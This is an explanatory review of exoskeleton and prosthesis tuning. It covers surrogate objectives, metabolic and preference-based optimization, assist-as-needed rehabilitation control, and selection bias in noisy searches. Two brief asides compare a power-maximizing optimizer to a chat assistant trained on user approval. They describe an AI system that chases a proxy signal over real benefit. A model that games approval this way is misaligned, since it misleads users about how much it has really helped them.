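### Why the most power is not the least effort

The exoskeleton can measure mechanical power directly, without a model, but power is an imperfect surrogate for the energy saving. In the 2021 training study, tuning raised power far more than it raised the saving.

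An invented example shows how a surrogate can look good in a set of tests and then fail as an objective. Suppose that power is proportional to peak torque $T$, in newton metres per kilogram, and that the energy saving in watts per kilogram is $4T - 3T^2$. An engineer tests six settings:

| Peak torque (Nm/kg) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving (W/kg) | 0 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.00 |

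The correlation between power and saving is 0.75, but an optimizer that maximizes power will choose a torque of 1.0 and save 1.00, although a torque of 0.67 would save 1.33. If the engineer fits a stronger motor that can reach 1.4, the optimizer will choose 1.4, and the person will use more energy than with no assistance. The correlation comes mostly from the weak settings, which give little power and save little energy. The optimizer chooses settings at the other end of the range, where more power means a smaller saving. A chat assistant trained on user approval could have the same problem.

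The 2022 model gives another reason to doubt that more power is better. Power depends partly on how fast the joint turns, and the model gave worse scores to control laws that made the ankle turn quickly during push-off. Between two control laws with equal torque, it therefore tended to rank the one with less power higher. This evidence comes from the model's individual weights, though, which are hard to interpret because the inputs are correlated.

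Some simple measurements do better. Ramadurai, Jeong and Kim (2023), in *Predicting the metabolic cost of exoskeleton-assisted squatting using foot pressure features*, estimated the energy used in squatting from how the centre of pressure moved under the foot. In five people, the mean error was 0.55 watts per kilogram, and the estimates correlated strongly with the breath readings ($r = 0.89$). Given the example above, the correlation only justifies going on to the next test. The paper also describes an earlier walking experiment that went further by using the symmetry of the forces under the two feet as an optimizer's objective. Eight people used 15% less energy than with standard assistance.

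### What breath readings leave out

Metabolic cost is itself an incomplete measure of how demanding walking is. It adds up energy use across the whole body, so it can't show that one muscle is close to exhaustion while others are not. Knee pain, heavy loading on the knee and the attention needed to stay upright may hardly affect it. Slade and colleagues list joint loading, injury risk, fatigue and pain among the outcomes that are hard to measure directly, partly because each develops differently in different people.

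In *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking*, McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues (2022) gave ten people a choice between saving energy and sparing their muscles. They could walk on a level treadmill in a crouch, with their heads below a virtual ceiling at 93% of their height, or walk upright on a slope. Crouching puts a heavy load on the muscles that straighten the knee, while a slope spreads the work more evenly. For each of five gradients from 0 to 24%, people tried both for three minutes and then chose one for another five.

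To measure overburdened muscles, the researchers recorded the electrical activity of seven leg muscles, squared each muscle's activity, and averaged the results. Squaring gives extra weight to hard-working muscles. Two muscles working at 0.5 each have a mean square of 0.25, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have the same total activity but a mean square of 0.41.

All ten people chose the slope over crouching up to a gradient of 12%, and seven still chose it at 18%. Seven people's data showed a clear conflict between energy use and the muscle measure. Walking on the steepest slope they accepted took an average of 19% more energy than crouching, but crouching scored 66% higher on the muscle measure. Energy still mattered to them, as walking on the first slope they rejected took about 52% more energy than crouching and no longer had a clear advantage for the muscles.

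The result could also mean that people were trying to save energy but misjudged how much they were using. McDonald and colleagues raise this possibility because crouching also scored worse on a measure that accounts for muscle size and should track energy use more closely. Three minutes is a short time to learn how much energy an unfamiliar gait uses, and most walkers in the knee exoskeleton experiments needed guidance to find the gait that used the least. People also had to watch a screen while crouching to avoid the virtual ceiling, and some may have wanted to get away from that task. Whichever explanation is right, a device that saved energy by overloading the thigh muscles would probably be unpopular with its wearers.

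Antos, Kording and Gordon (2021), in *Energy expenditure does not explain step length-width choices during walking*, found a similar mismatch without a crouch. On average, people preferred longer steps to shorter, wider ones that took less energy. When 15 participants ranked several ways of stepping by preference and by how much energy they seemed to take, only seven gave the same order both times. The others were knowingly choosing something besides low effort. The journal version is titled *Energy expenditure does not solely explain step length–width choices during walking*. The added "solely" is fair, because people's favourite gait in steady walking on level ground does tend to be near the energy minimum, as a 2025 review, *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, confirms. But knowing someone's favourite gait doesn't reveal how they would choose between two gaits that are both away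 from the minimum, and an optimizer often compares settings like that.

Other experiments suggest that people consider more than energy when they walk. In *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, a model that penalizes time as well as energy use reproduced the general pattern of how people speed up and slow down over a walk. That would explain why the outdoor exoskeleton users walked faster instead of saving as much energy as they could. In *Evidence of Energetic Optimization during Adaptation Differs for Metabolic, Mechanical, and Perceptual Estimates of Energetic Cost* (2017), people walked on a treadmill with a separate belt for each leg. Steps of equal length, long thought to be the goal of adaptation on such a treadmill, did not use the least metabolic energy, but they did minimize a combination of metabolic energy and mechanical measures from the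 legs. McDonald and colleagues also cite research in which people accepted a more tiring way of walking to reduce mental effort.

The trade-off between balance and energy use may be most direct in people at risk of falling. *The Cost of Imbalance*, a 2026 study of people with multiple sclerosis, found that larger sideways safety margins were associated with higher energy use per metre, especially at slower speeds, but the margins may not have caused it. If they did, an exoskeleton tuned only to reduce energy use could do so by making its wearer less stable.

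Saving energy doesn't always conflict with other goals. In the squatting data, Ramadurai and colleagues found that people used more energy when the ankle rolled outward, a movement that other research links to chronic injury. A search for lower energy use would have discouraged that movement.

But lower energy use can hide added strain elsewhere in the body. Poggensee and Collins found that when assistance was strong, muscles at joints without a motor were more active. *Why Some Exoskeletons Make Walking Easier Than Others* describes a controller that reduced muscle effort and metabolic rate compared with another controller but increased the interaction torque, the turning force between leg and device. Higher torque could put more pressure on the skin or reduce comfort, which breath measurements would not detect.

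The same result casts doubt on using interaction torque as a sign of muscle effort, because here the two moved in opposite directions. Monteiro and colleagues added interaction torque to their objective for this reason, to measure more than energy. It may still be a good surrogate for effort on their knee exoskeleton, which is a different device, but it would need the same kind of validation that a surrogate for energy needs.

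Adding more costs also forces the designer to decide how much each one matters. With $k$ measured costs, the usual objective is a weighted sum:

$$J = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_kc_k$$

Monteiro and colleagues gave energy and interaction torque equal weights after some trial and error. Because the two have different units, equal weights make one unit of torque count as much as one unit of energy, so changing the unit of torque would change which control law scores best. Slade and colleagues suggest inferring the weights from how each person responds to different settings, or asking users what they prefer. The weights would also have to change over time, since a person who is tired or walking somewhere risky may give up some energy savings for stability.

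## Exoskeletons tuned by the wearer's preference

Wearers asked which of two settings they prefer can weigh effort, comfort, balance and pain together, so the method needs no breathing mask and no formula that weights each factor. It also gives wearers a say in how the device behaves. In the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), the engineer Kim Ingraham argues that people won't wear an exoskeleton they don't enjoy, however much it helps them.

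### Learning from comparisons

People find it hard to score a setting consistently. Slade and colleagues report that they are far more consistent when they compare two settings they have just tried. Most preference-based methods therefore ask for comparisons and work backward to a hidden score for each setting. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used this model of how a person answers:

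$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f_i - f_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the hidden scores, $\sigma$ is the size of the random error in the person's judgement, and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The person's answer is more predictable when the scores are further apart.

Suppose a wearer tries weak, medium and strong assistance, and prefers medium to strong, strong to weak, and medium to weak. Assume that each score starts with a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ is 1. After the three answers, the most probable scores are 0.64 for medium, 0 for strong and −0.64 for weak. With those scores, the wearer would choose medium over strong 74% of the time and medium over weak 90% of the time. If the wearer had preferred weak to medium instead, the three answers would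 form a circle and the most probable scores would all stay at 0. The model treats such contradictions as errors of judgement, and resolving them takes more comparisons.

In real models, each answer also changes the estimates for similar settings, as it did in the model for the hip exosuit. Tucker and colleagues' algorithm chooses the next setting to test by drawing a random set of scores that fits the answers so far and picking the setting with the highest score. The draws differ widely at first, so the algorithm tries a wide range of settings, but later draws mostly agree.

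They tested this on Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorized joints, built to walk for people who can't. Three able-bodied people tried step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each of 20 trials, they compared the step length with the previous one and could ask for longer or shorter steps. Each person then ranked the three step lengths the model had scored highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's. Random rankings would all match once in 216 times, though telling the best from the worst is an easy test.

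The researchers also measured wearers' breathing, but it didn't indicate what they preferred. Atalante's wearers can walk without effort, so minimizing their energy use makes little sense. In a follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) handled more gait settings by searching along one line at a time, and again found that users valued different things. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) found distinct preferences among eight healthy users of a hip exoskeleton.

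### Fewer questions

In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons using sample efficient active learning*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on preferences they had already collected, to shorten the search for each new wearer's preferred settings. The wearer chose between two assistance profiles and then got another to compare, as ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* describes. The earlier preferences help only if a new wearer resembles the people who gave them.

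The method in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed no data from other people. They list it as taking 20 rounds to tune six settings, compared with 50 rounds to tune four for Lee's method. In each round, the computer offered two hip torque curves, one chosen mainly for its estimated score and the other with more weight given to uncertainty. Five people who already knew the device took about 20 minutes per search, including the tests at the end.

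In those tests, wearers chose the tuned curve over a random one 90.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the search found something people liked, but weak evidence that it tuned the curve precisely, because many random curves are poor. People also chose the tuned curve less often when the random one resembled it. Twenty choices between two options can distinguish at most about a million settings, or ten levels for each of six parameters, and errors of judgement make the real precision lower.

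The paper's abstract gives an energy saving of 14.5 to 15.4% compared with "unassisted walking", which here means walking in the exoskeleton with the assistance off. Compared with wearing no exoskeleton, the saving was 8.6 to 13.0% on a treadmill and 4.5% outdoors, in tests with only two or three people. Liu and colleagues did not compare the tuned curves with good generic assistance, so it is unclear how much the wearers' answers contributed to the savings.

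### Letting wearers tune the device themselves

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) had wearers tune the exoskeletons themselves instead of using a search algorithm. Twenty-four people walked in ankle exoskeletons and adjusted them by moving a finger across a blank grid on a touchscreen. The grid's two axes controlled the size and timing of the peak torque. The researchers rearranged the grid between trials, so people could find their favourite setting again only by feel.

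Wearers settled on a setting in 105 seconds on average. Repeated choices by the same person had a standard deviation of 1.7 newton metres in torque and 1.5% of the stride in timing. Across the group, preferred torque ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton metres and preferred timing from 54.1 to 59.2% of the stride. The differences in torque are much too large to be random error. The range in timing is only about three and a half times the standard deviation of repeated choices, so some of it may be noise. Height and weight did not predict what people chose.

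Half the participants knew nothing about exoskeletons beforehand. These novices preferred more torque as the experiment went on, and the knowledgeable half preferred more torque than the novices did. The University of Michigan attributes the difference between the groups to experience, but according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022), the knowledgeable group included people who had only heard of exoskeletons. Expectations may therefore explain part of the difference. The increase among the novices is better evidence that exposure changes preferences, because it occurred within the same people.

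Neither Ingraham's group nor Lee's measured energy use, so their participants' preferred settings can be compared only roughly with energy-optimal settings from other experiments. In the 2021 training study, the successful searches ended with peak torque at about 54% of the stride, the early end of the range that Ingraham's participants preferred. The amount of torque differed much more. The trained walkers' average of 0.68 newton metres per kilogram would give a 70-kilogram person about 48 newton metres, more than twice the highest torque anyone preferred in Ingraham's study. The device's limit doesn't fully explain this difference, because nobody chose the maximum, according to Exoskeleton Report. Lack of practice probably explains some of it, since novices in the training study also found strong assistance uncomfortable at first.

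In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), eleven novices used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton whose peak torque was fixed. They took 10.9 minutes on average and typically tried about 30 settings. The settings they chose cut metabolic cost by 16.6% compared with wearing the device at zero torque. Schäfer and colleagues used the exoskeleton's weight to estimate a 13.1% reduction compared with wearing no device.

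On average, two of the four preferred timings were within about one percentage point of the energy-optimal values from earlier hip experiments, and the other two were 5.5 and 7.2 points away. A third hip experiment had found optima up to 11.6 points away from the preferred timings. These gaps may have had little effect on the wearers' energy use, which did not change significantly when the researchers moved one timing at a time by up to 8 points.

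If many settings require about the same energy, people can choose the most comfortable one without using much more. But in that case, another person's settings might have saved nearly as much energy, so the 16.6% saving is not evidence that individual tuning was necessary. Changing several timings at once might also have raised energy use more than changing one.

People felt less in control with the assistance they had just chosen than with zero torque. Their average score on a short questionnaire about whether their movements felt like their own was 0.49 with the assistance and 0.80 without it. They were all new to the device, and more practice might have narrowed the gap.

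### How large a saving people notice

Wearers can take energy use into account only if they can feel it. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022) tested this with ten people wearing ankle exoskeletons. The assistance changed at random every two minutes while the researchers measured their breath. After each change, participants gave a thumbs up or down to show whether they were working harder than before.

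On average, metabolic rate had to change by 22.7% before people could tell whether it had risen or fallen 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This threshold varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. According to Medrano and colleagues, modern exoskeletons reduce metabolic rate by about 14% compared with wearing no device.

The curve they fitted to the answers implies that a person of average sensitivity would judge a 14% difference correctly about 66% of the time and a 5% difference about 56% of the time. If the errors were independent, a majority vote of about 20 comparisons would pick the better of two settings 95% of the time when they differed by 14%. A 5% difference would require about 180 comparisons, or six hours of walking at two minutes each. Preference can therefore steer a wearer away from tiring settings, but it is poorly suited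 to choosing between settings that differ by only a few percent. Schäfer and colleagues suggest letting the wearer narrow the range first and then running a short search that measures a specific objective.

The experiment tested conscious judgement, but people also respond to effort unconsciously. Walkers in the knee exoskeleton experiments moved toward the energy minimum without noticing, and a search that relies on wearers' answers misses this response.

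People may also value assistance without being able to detect a particular energy saving. In *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance* (Medrano, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), participants bid the payment they wanted for walking uphill for two minutes at a time. The lowest bidder walked and received the second-lowest bid, while the others rested. Winners could not raise their payment by bidding higher, so the best strategy was to bid the lowest payment they would accept. If an exoskeleton makes walking easier or more pleasant, people should accept less money to walk.

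The assistance alone was worth 33.8% to the average participant, but wearing the unpowered device had a value of −31.8%. Among the 16 people who compared assisted walking with normal shoes, the net value of 5.8% was not significantly different from zero. Some people gained a lot, while others would have needed extra pay to wear the device. A person can therefore clearly prefer one setting to another and still prefer not to wear the exoskeleton at all. Participants in a pairwise search can't choose that option unless the experimenters include it.

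### When the wearer and the sensors disagree

Wearers can also explain what is wrong with a setting. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote control programs for an elbow exoskeleton. One 20-year-old man tried the programs while curling a dumbbell, lifting a box and carrying a 17.5-kilogram bag of water. Each model then received his comments, recordings of his muscle activity and a report of whether he had finished the task, and could revise its program once for each task.

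The first programs prevented him from finishing in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and task. After the feedback, he finished in all 15. But his opinion often didn't match the muscle recordings. He was "highly dissatisfied" with three of the models' revised programs when carrying the bag, although three of the four arm muscles measured were less active than without the exoskeleton. In the dumbbell task, the first program from one GPT model cut triceps activity by 39.2%, but its help felt abrupt and resisted him as he lowered his arm. The revised version satisfied him but cut triceps activity by only 20.6%.

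The participant's comments identified a fault that a score based on muscle activity would have rewarded. With one participant and one round of revision, the experiment can't show how well the method works for other people. The programs also didn't adjust well to unexpected events. When he dropped the bag early, one kept assisting as if he were still holding it.

This kind of evidence supports treating preference as an outcome in its own right. Slade and colleagues go further and expect people's preference for using a device to predict whether they adopt it. That is plausible, but these experiments lasted hours or days and did not track whether people kept wearing the devices. Comfort in a laboratory may not predict use in daily life, where the device also has to be worth its price and the trouble of putting it on.

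Preference is a worse guide to harm that builds up slowly. Schäfer's participants spent about 19 seconds on each setting, and Ingraham's spent roughly a third of that or less. Nobody can feel in that time whether a setting will leave a knee sore the next day or weaken a muscle over several months. Two minutes of breath measurements can't detect those harms either. Slade and colleagues acknowledge that preference may conflict with long-term health and suggest restricting the search or adding other terms to the objective.

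Changes in preference are also hard to interpret. The novices who came to want more torque may have learned to use it, as people did in the training study, or may just have got used to the push. Over months, wanting more help could also be a sign of weakening muscles. The wearer's answers would look the same in each case, so researchers would also need to measure energy use and unassisted strength to tell the cases apart. Users' ratings of a chatbot are ambiguous in the same way.

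Changing preferences also cause problems for the algorithms, because the basic preference model, like the hip exosuit's model, never discounts old data. Its estimate can therefore fall between what the person used to like and what they like now. Asking again is the simplest remedy, and it is quick when people can retune two settings in under two minutes.

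## Personalization that brought little: a prosthesis study and a gait-training study

Most of the searches described so far found settings that beat at least one baseline. In two other studies, researchers used much the same algorithm, retested the tuned settings carefully, and found no clear benefit.

### Tuning a prosthetic ankle

In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (2021), Welker, Voloshina and colleagues tuned a motor-driven artificial ankle and foot for five people with one leg missing below the knee. They searched for a control law with CMA-ES, taking two minutes of breath readings for each one they tried. This procedure had worked for ankle exoskeletons in 2017.

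They tried five kinds of control law. One set how stiff the heel was and how much energy it gave back. Another imitated a calf muscle and its tendon, and a third tilted the foot sideways to correct the wearer's balance. The other two added a torque curve like the exoskeleton's to a springy ankle, with either four or five settings to tune. After each search, the person walked with the tuned settings, with generic settings, and on their own everyday prosthesis. The table gives energy use in watts per kilogram:

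| Control law | Person | Tuned | Generic | Own prosthesis | Tuned compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heel stiffness | 1 | 3.57 | 3.70 | 3.21 | −3.5% |
| Artificial muscle | 2 | 2.81 | 2.77 | 2.49 | +1.4% |
| Balance | 3 | 2.45 | 2.48 | 2.30 | −1.2% |
| Balance | 4 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.54 | +9.1% |
| Torque curve, five settings | 1 | 3.28 | 3.38 | 2.83 | −3.0% |
| Torque curve, four settings | 1 | 3.23 | 3.07 | 3.40 | +5.2% |
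| Torque curve, four settings | 5 | 4.14 | 4.12 | 3.67 | +0.5% |
| Torque curve, four settings, ten minutes each | 2 | 3.25 | 3.03 | 2.61 | +7.2% |

On average, people used about 2% more energy with the tuned settings than with the generic ones. In six of the eight comparisons, they used the least energy on their own prosthesis, which has no motor. Figures can be compared only within a row. Person 1 walked at the same speed in all three of his experiments, but his energy use on his own prosthesis ranged from 2.83 to 3.40, a difference of 20%.

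In the search with five settings, the best peak torque was almost zero, so the tuned ankle behaved like a plain spring. The researchers then fixed the torque at a much higher value and tuned the other four settings. This allowed the timing settings to have an effect, but it also ruled out the near-zero torque that had worked best in the first search.

Welker and colleagues doubt that the control laws were to blame, because they tried several very different ones, and earlier researchers had cut energy use with similar ones. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the result either. One man walked for more than five hours, ten minutes on each control law, and his tuned settings still did worse than the generic ones. His longer trials also showed that the short ones were noisy. The two-minute estimates identified the same best control law as data from the end of the ten minutes in only half of the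 generations, though they always identified two of the best three.

The researchers think the cause is more likely to be how people with amputation sense, learn and choose a way of walking. An exoskeleton wearer can feel the torque at the ankle and move the ankle to use it, but a prosthesis user has to sense the device through the socket and the joints above it. People who fall more often may also care more about stability than about energy, and a series of strange control laws could make them walk more cautiously. Learning may take longer, too. Participants had lived with an amputation for 3 to 26 years but had only one or two minutes to get used to the device before each search.

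With one or two people per control law, the experiment can't separate these explanations. *Foot contact forces can be used to personalize a wearable robot* (2022) offers a clue about one of them, that users couldn't move the prosthetic ankle directly. Eight healthy men wore a prosthesis under a cast boot that held the ankle still, so they had the same limitation. This was apparently the foot-force experiment mentioned earlier, where the search did save energy, so the limitation alone probably doesn't make a search fail.

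The generic settings were also hard to beat because the researchers had adjusted some of them for each person's comfort, which made them slightly personalized already.

Asking the users did not help. Two men told the experimenters how to adjust the torque curve as they walked, and walking with the settings they chose took more energy than with any others in the test. When one of them later tried the options without knowing which was which, he said his own choice had "definitely not enough push-off" and the settings from the breath-based search had "a perfect amount". In another search, a man compared each control law with the previous one after 23 seconds of walking. He ranked the final result last, behind the generic settings and the search's starting point.

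A 2023 study, *Using human-in-the-loop optimization for guiding manual prosthesis adjustments*, tested an algorithm on a simpler problem, finding the best height for the prosthesis's pylon and for the shoe heel on the other foot. The algorithm found both heights for some people and one or neither for others. Together, the two adjustments did not affect how sharply weight landed on the other leg.

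### Why a training robot should help less

The gait-training study had a different aim from the experiments that reduced effort. Rehabilitation robots help people practise movements after a stroke or spinal cord injury so that they can later move better without the robot. If the robot makes the movements for them, they may not get enough practice.

Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, describe people with partial spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy walking in a stiff robot than with therapists helping by hand. The review calls this reduction in effort slacking and suggests that it could slow recovery. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small, which doesn't require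 laziness or a decision to stop trying. An optimizer that minimized the user's energy use would favour the settings that encouraged slacking most.

Assist-as-needed control gives a person only as much help as they need to complete a movement. One approach lets the person move freely within a band around the target path. Another waits for the person to start moving before helping, though the person can then stop making an effort and let the device move them. A third gradually reduces the help, but increases it again when the person makes errors.

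Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a controller of the fading kind. They looked for the robot force that would minimize a weighted sum of squared movement error and squared force. Without a term for the size of the impairment, the rule is:

$$R_{i+1} = f_R R_i - g_R K e_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the robot's force on step $i$, and $e_i$ is how far the foot was above its target height. The forgetting factor $f_R$ is below 1, so the first term makes the force fade from step to step. The second term adds force against the error. The gain $g_R$ sets how strongly the robot reacts, and $K$ is the stiffness of the leg.

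Earlier experiments suggested that people adjust their own muscle force $u_i$ by a similar rule:

$$u_{i+1} = f_H u_i - g_H e_i$$

The average human forgetting factor $f_H$ was 0.76. With the weights the researchers chose, $f_R$ comes to 0.40. After five steps without error, the robot's force would fall to 1% of its starting value and the person's to 25%. Because the robot's force falls faster, errors reappear and the person has to deal with them. If $f_R$ were 0.90, the robot would still supply 59% of its starting force after five steps, and the person's force would fall faster than the robot's.

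The same rules show whether the person or the robot does more of the work. If a small error persists, each force settles at the error times the gain, divided by one minus the forgetting factor. The person supplies about 3.3 newtons per centimetre of error. The robot supplies 1.3 with a forgetting factor of 0.40 and 7.8 with a factor of 0.90.

Emken and colleagues tested this on ten healthy people on a treadmill. A robot pushed one leg upward as it swung forward, with a force of about 6% of body weight, and also helped the person resist that push. To measure learning, the researchers removed the push without warning. People who had learned to resist it then stepped too low.

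The assistance kept errors small and then declined, but normal variation in step height stopped it from reaching zero. Once the controller gave little weight to errors within the normal range, the assistance faded completely, and people learned about as much as they had without assistance. When four people tried a forgetting factor of 0.90, the robot ended up cancelling 62 to 117% of the push, and they learned significantly less.

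### Slacking after a stroke

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, built a similar controller for an arm exoskeleton. It estimated the force a person could not supply at each of 120 points in the space in front of them and updated these estimates as the person moved. They tested it on 11 people at least six months after a stroke.

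The participants followed a target from side to side. Without forgetting, the robot gradually came to support nearly the whole weight of the arm, even for people with mild impairments who were trying to do the task. With forgetting, less impaired people got less support, and tracking errors were larger but stayed under two centimetres. The researchers used the highest forgetting rate at which the robot could still bring a relaxed arm to the target in pilot tests, so a patient who couldn't contribute would still complete the movement.

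This is good evidence that the forgetting term prevents slacking, but Wolbrecht and colleagues did not test whether it improves recovery. Clinical trials provide only indirect evidence on that question. *Technologies and combination therapies for enhancing movement training* describes a trial of 48 people who could walk after a stroke. Training in a fairly rigid robot improved walking speed about half as much as training with a therapist. Slacking may explain the difference, but the robot also made the steps less varied, which could have hindered learning on its own.

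A small trial of a hand robot seems to point the other way. In *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy*, seven people who had robotic assistance throughout their training gained 5.3 points on a test of arm function, while six who had it for only the second half gained 2.8. But this robot gave people time to try each movement before assisting, so even full assistance left room for effort. The groups also differed at the start in the average time since their strokes, which was 14 months in one group and 58 months in the other.

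*Patient performance assessment methods for upper extremity rehabilitation in assist-as-needed therapy strategies* describes another trial, in which 12 stroke patients received assist-as-needed training and 12 others received an equal amount of conventional training. Both groups improved. The trial can't show how much adapting the assistance helped, because nobody trained with the same robot set to fixed assistance.

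### Two days of personalized gait training

In *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training*, Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked whether a search could improve assist-as-needed control by fitting it to each person. Six healthy adults who had never used a wearable robot walked in a leg exoskeleton. A screen showed one leg's movement beside a target path of hip and knee angles. The exoskeleton pushed the leg back toward the path only when it strayed too far.

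CMA-ES tuned how stiffly the exoskeleton pushed at that leg's hip and knee. Its objective combined the robot's effort, the tracking error and a small penalty for stiffness. According to the paper, the weights put tracking first, but they are 3 for the robot's effort, 1 for tracking and 0.1 for stiffness. If the optimizer used those weights, the tuning may have favored keeping the robot passive over following the path.

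Each person tried 70 combinations of stiffness over two days, for one minute each. At the end of each day, they walked for three minutes at a time, in random order, with a baseline stiffness, the best-scoring combination from the search, and the final centre of the CMA-ES cloud.

The search reached different settings for different people, usually with a stiffer knee than hip. For four of the six, the centre of the search moved fairly smoothly, which looked like convergence. But in the tests, performance did not differ significantly between the baseline, the best-scoring combination and the final centre. It improved significantly from the first day to the second, whichever settings people used.

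Christou and colleagues suggest that variation within each person hid any benefit. People were tiring, learning and losing concentration while the algorithm compared settings. They may also have been using the assistance for other purposes, such as comfort, while the algorithm was tuning it for accurate steps. The settings may also have hardly mattered, since this kind of controller is designed to work over a range of stiffness. Six people are too few to rule out a small benefit, but practice clearly mattered more than tuning here.

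### How a useless setting can look good

The best-scoring combination in the gait study was the best of up to 70 noisy one-minute tests, so its score was bound to flatter it. A smaller example shows the size of the effect. Suppose eight settings are all equally useless, and each two-minute energy estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 4%, similar to the error that Lakmazaheri and colleagues cite. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations better than the mean:

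$$1.42 \times 4\% \approx 5.7\%$$

The winning setting therefore looks about 5.7% better than average, although it saves nothing. With 70 tests, the expected illusion grows to about 9.5%.

Real settings do differ, so part of the apparent benefit is real. If the true energy savings of the eight settings have a standard deviation of 2%, the setting with the best measurement will look about 6.4% better than average. On average, only a fifth of that benefit, or about 1.3%, is real, because the true variance (4) is a fifth of the total variance (4 + 16).

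The same effect can arise when researchers compare whole experiments. In the prosthesis study, Welker and colleagues estimated the error of a metabolic measurement at 2 to 3%. With two trials per condition, the best of eight comparisons between equally good settings would be about 3.6% by chance. The best participant's result in the table is 3.5%, which would have looked like a success if reported alone.

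Retesting the chosen settings in new trials, alongside the alternatives, removes this bias because the new errors had no part in the choice.

The order of those trials also matters, since practice can make whatever comes last look better. One solution is a double-reversal order, such as generic, tuned, tuned, generic. Both conditions then have the same average position, so steady improvement or fatigue affects them equally. Randomizing the order also works with enough participants.

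A double reversal doesn't fully cancel changes that are uneven across trials. Suppose inexperience adds 0.15 watts per kilogram to a beginner's energy use in the first trial, then 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 in the next three. The generic setting is tested in the first and last trials, so on average it looks 0.045 watts per kilogram worse than an equally good tuned setting. Practice before the tests would reduce this error.

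In the older-adult study, two people walked faster in the last trials of the session, either because they were excited to finish or because they wanted to beat their earlier speed. The last treadmill trials were with zero torque and then normal shoes, so the extra speed made the assistance look less useful than it was.

### When personal tuning pays

Good evaluation can establish whether tuning helped. Whether it could have helped much depends on how different people are and how precisely a search can find their best settings. Suppose a person's energy use rises by $k(p-p^*)^2$ as a setting $p$ moves away from that person's best value $p^*$. Giving everyone the average of the best values costs $k$ times the variance of $p^*$ between people. A search that finds each person's best value with some random error costs $k$ times the variance of that error. The average gain from tuning is the difference:

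$$G = k\left(\sigma^2_{\text{people}} - \sigma^2_{\text{search}}\right)$$

Tuning therefore makes people worse off on average if the search lands farther from their best setting than the group average does. A large gain requires a setting that matters a lot, people who need clearly different values, and a precise search. The gait study may have lacked all three.

The results for older adults show how hard it is to measure this gain. Lakmazaheri and colleagues tuned ankle assistance for ten people with an average age of 72, over about four hours of training and search. The objective rewarded both speed and low energy use. With tuned assistance, people chose to walk 8% faster than when the device applied no torque and 3.6% faster than in normal shoes, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

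The average tuned curve was almost the same as the generic one. Both peaked at 0.54 newton metres per kilogram, the tuned curve at 52.3% of the stride and the generic one at 53%. Individual curves varied, which the researchers read as a sign that personalization matters, but some of that variation must be search error. The researchers also did not retest the generic curve, because they wanted to limit how much the participants had to walk. The study is good evidence that ankle assistance can help trained older adults compared with zero torque, but it can't show how much of the help was due to personal tuning. In young adults, tuning accounted for about a quarter of the total saving.

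The standard deviation of peak torque across these people was 0.10 newton metres per kilogram. In the invented example from the section on surrogates, where $k$ was 3, giving everyone the average torque would raise energy use by only 0.03 watts per kilogram, about 1% of the energy used in walking. Real curves may be steeper, but nobody has measured them well enough in older adults to say.

These older adults also had more to gain from practice. When the search ended, their step frequency was still 42% more variable than in normal walking. The researchers estimate that it would have taken 797 minutes to settle, compared with 229 minutes in younger people.

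Some users may need assistance more than others. In *Feasibility evaluation of a dual-mode ankle exoskeleton*, Fang, Harshe and colleagues (2022) found that older adults who used more energy to walk also saved more with ankle assistance. That is plausible, but measurement error could explain part of the relationship, since someone whose unassisted reading happened to be too high would appear both inefficient and greatly helped. Even if the relationship is real, it supports offering the device to those people, and a good generic control law might serve them well.

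Reinkensmeyer reports that stroke survivors with a poor sense of finger position did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training, and that about half of survivors have such a deficit. This fits the suggestion that missing sensation held back the prosthesis users, although the tasks are very different. If users can't feel what a device is doing, they may not learn to exploit a good setting, and a search that depends on that learning may find little improvement.

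Impaired users also can't walk as long during a search. Someone who tires after 20 minutes can test only ten control laws with breath measurements, barely more than one generation of CMA-ES. Unless people's needs differ widely, that time is probably better spent practising with a good generic control law.

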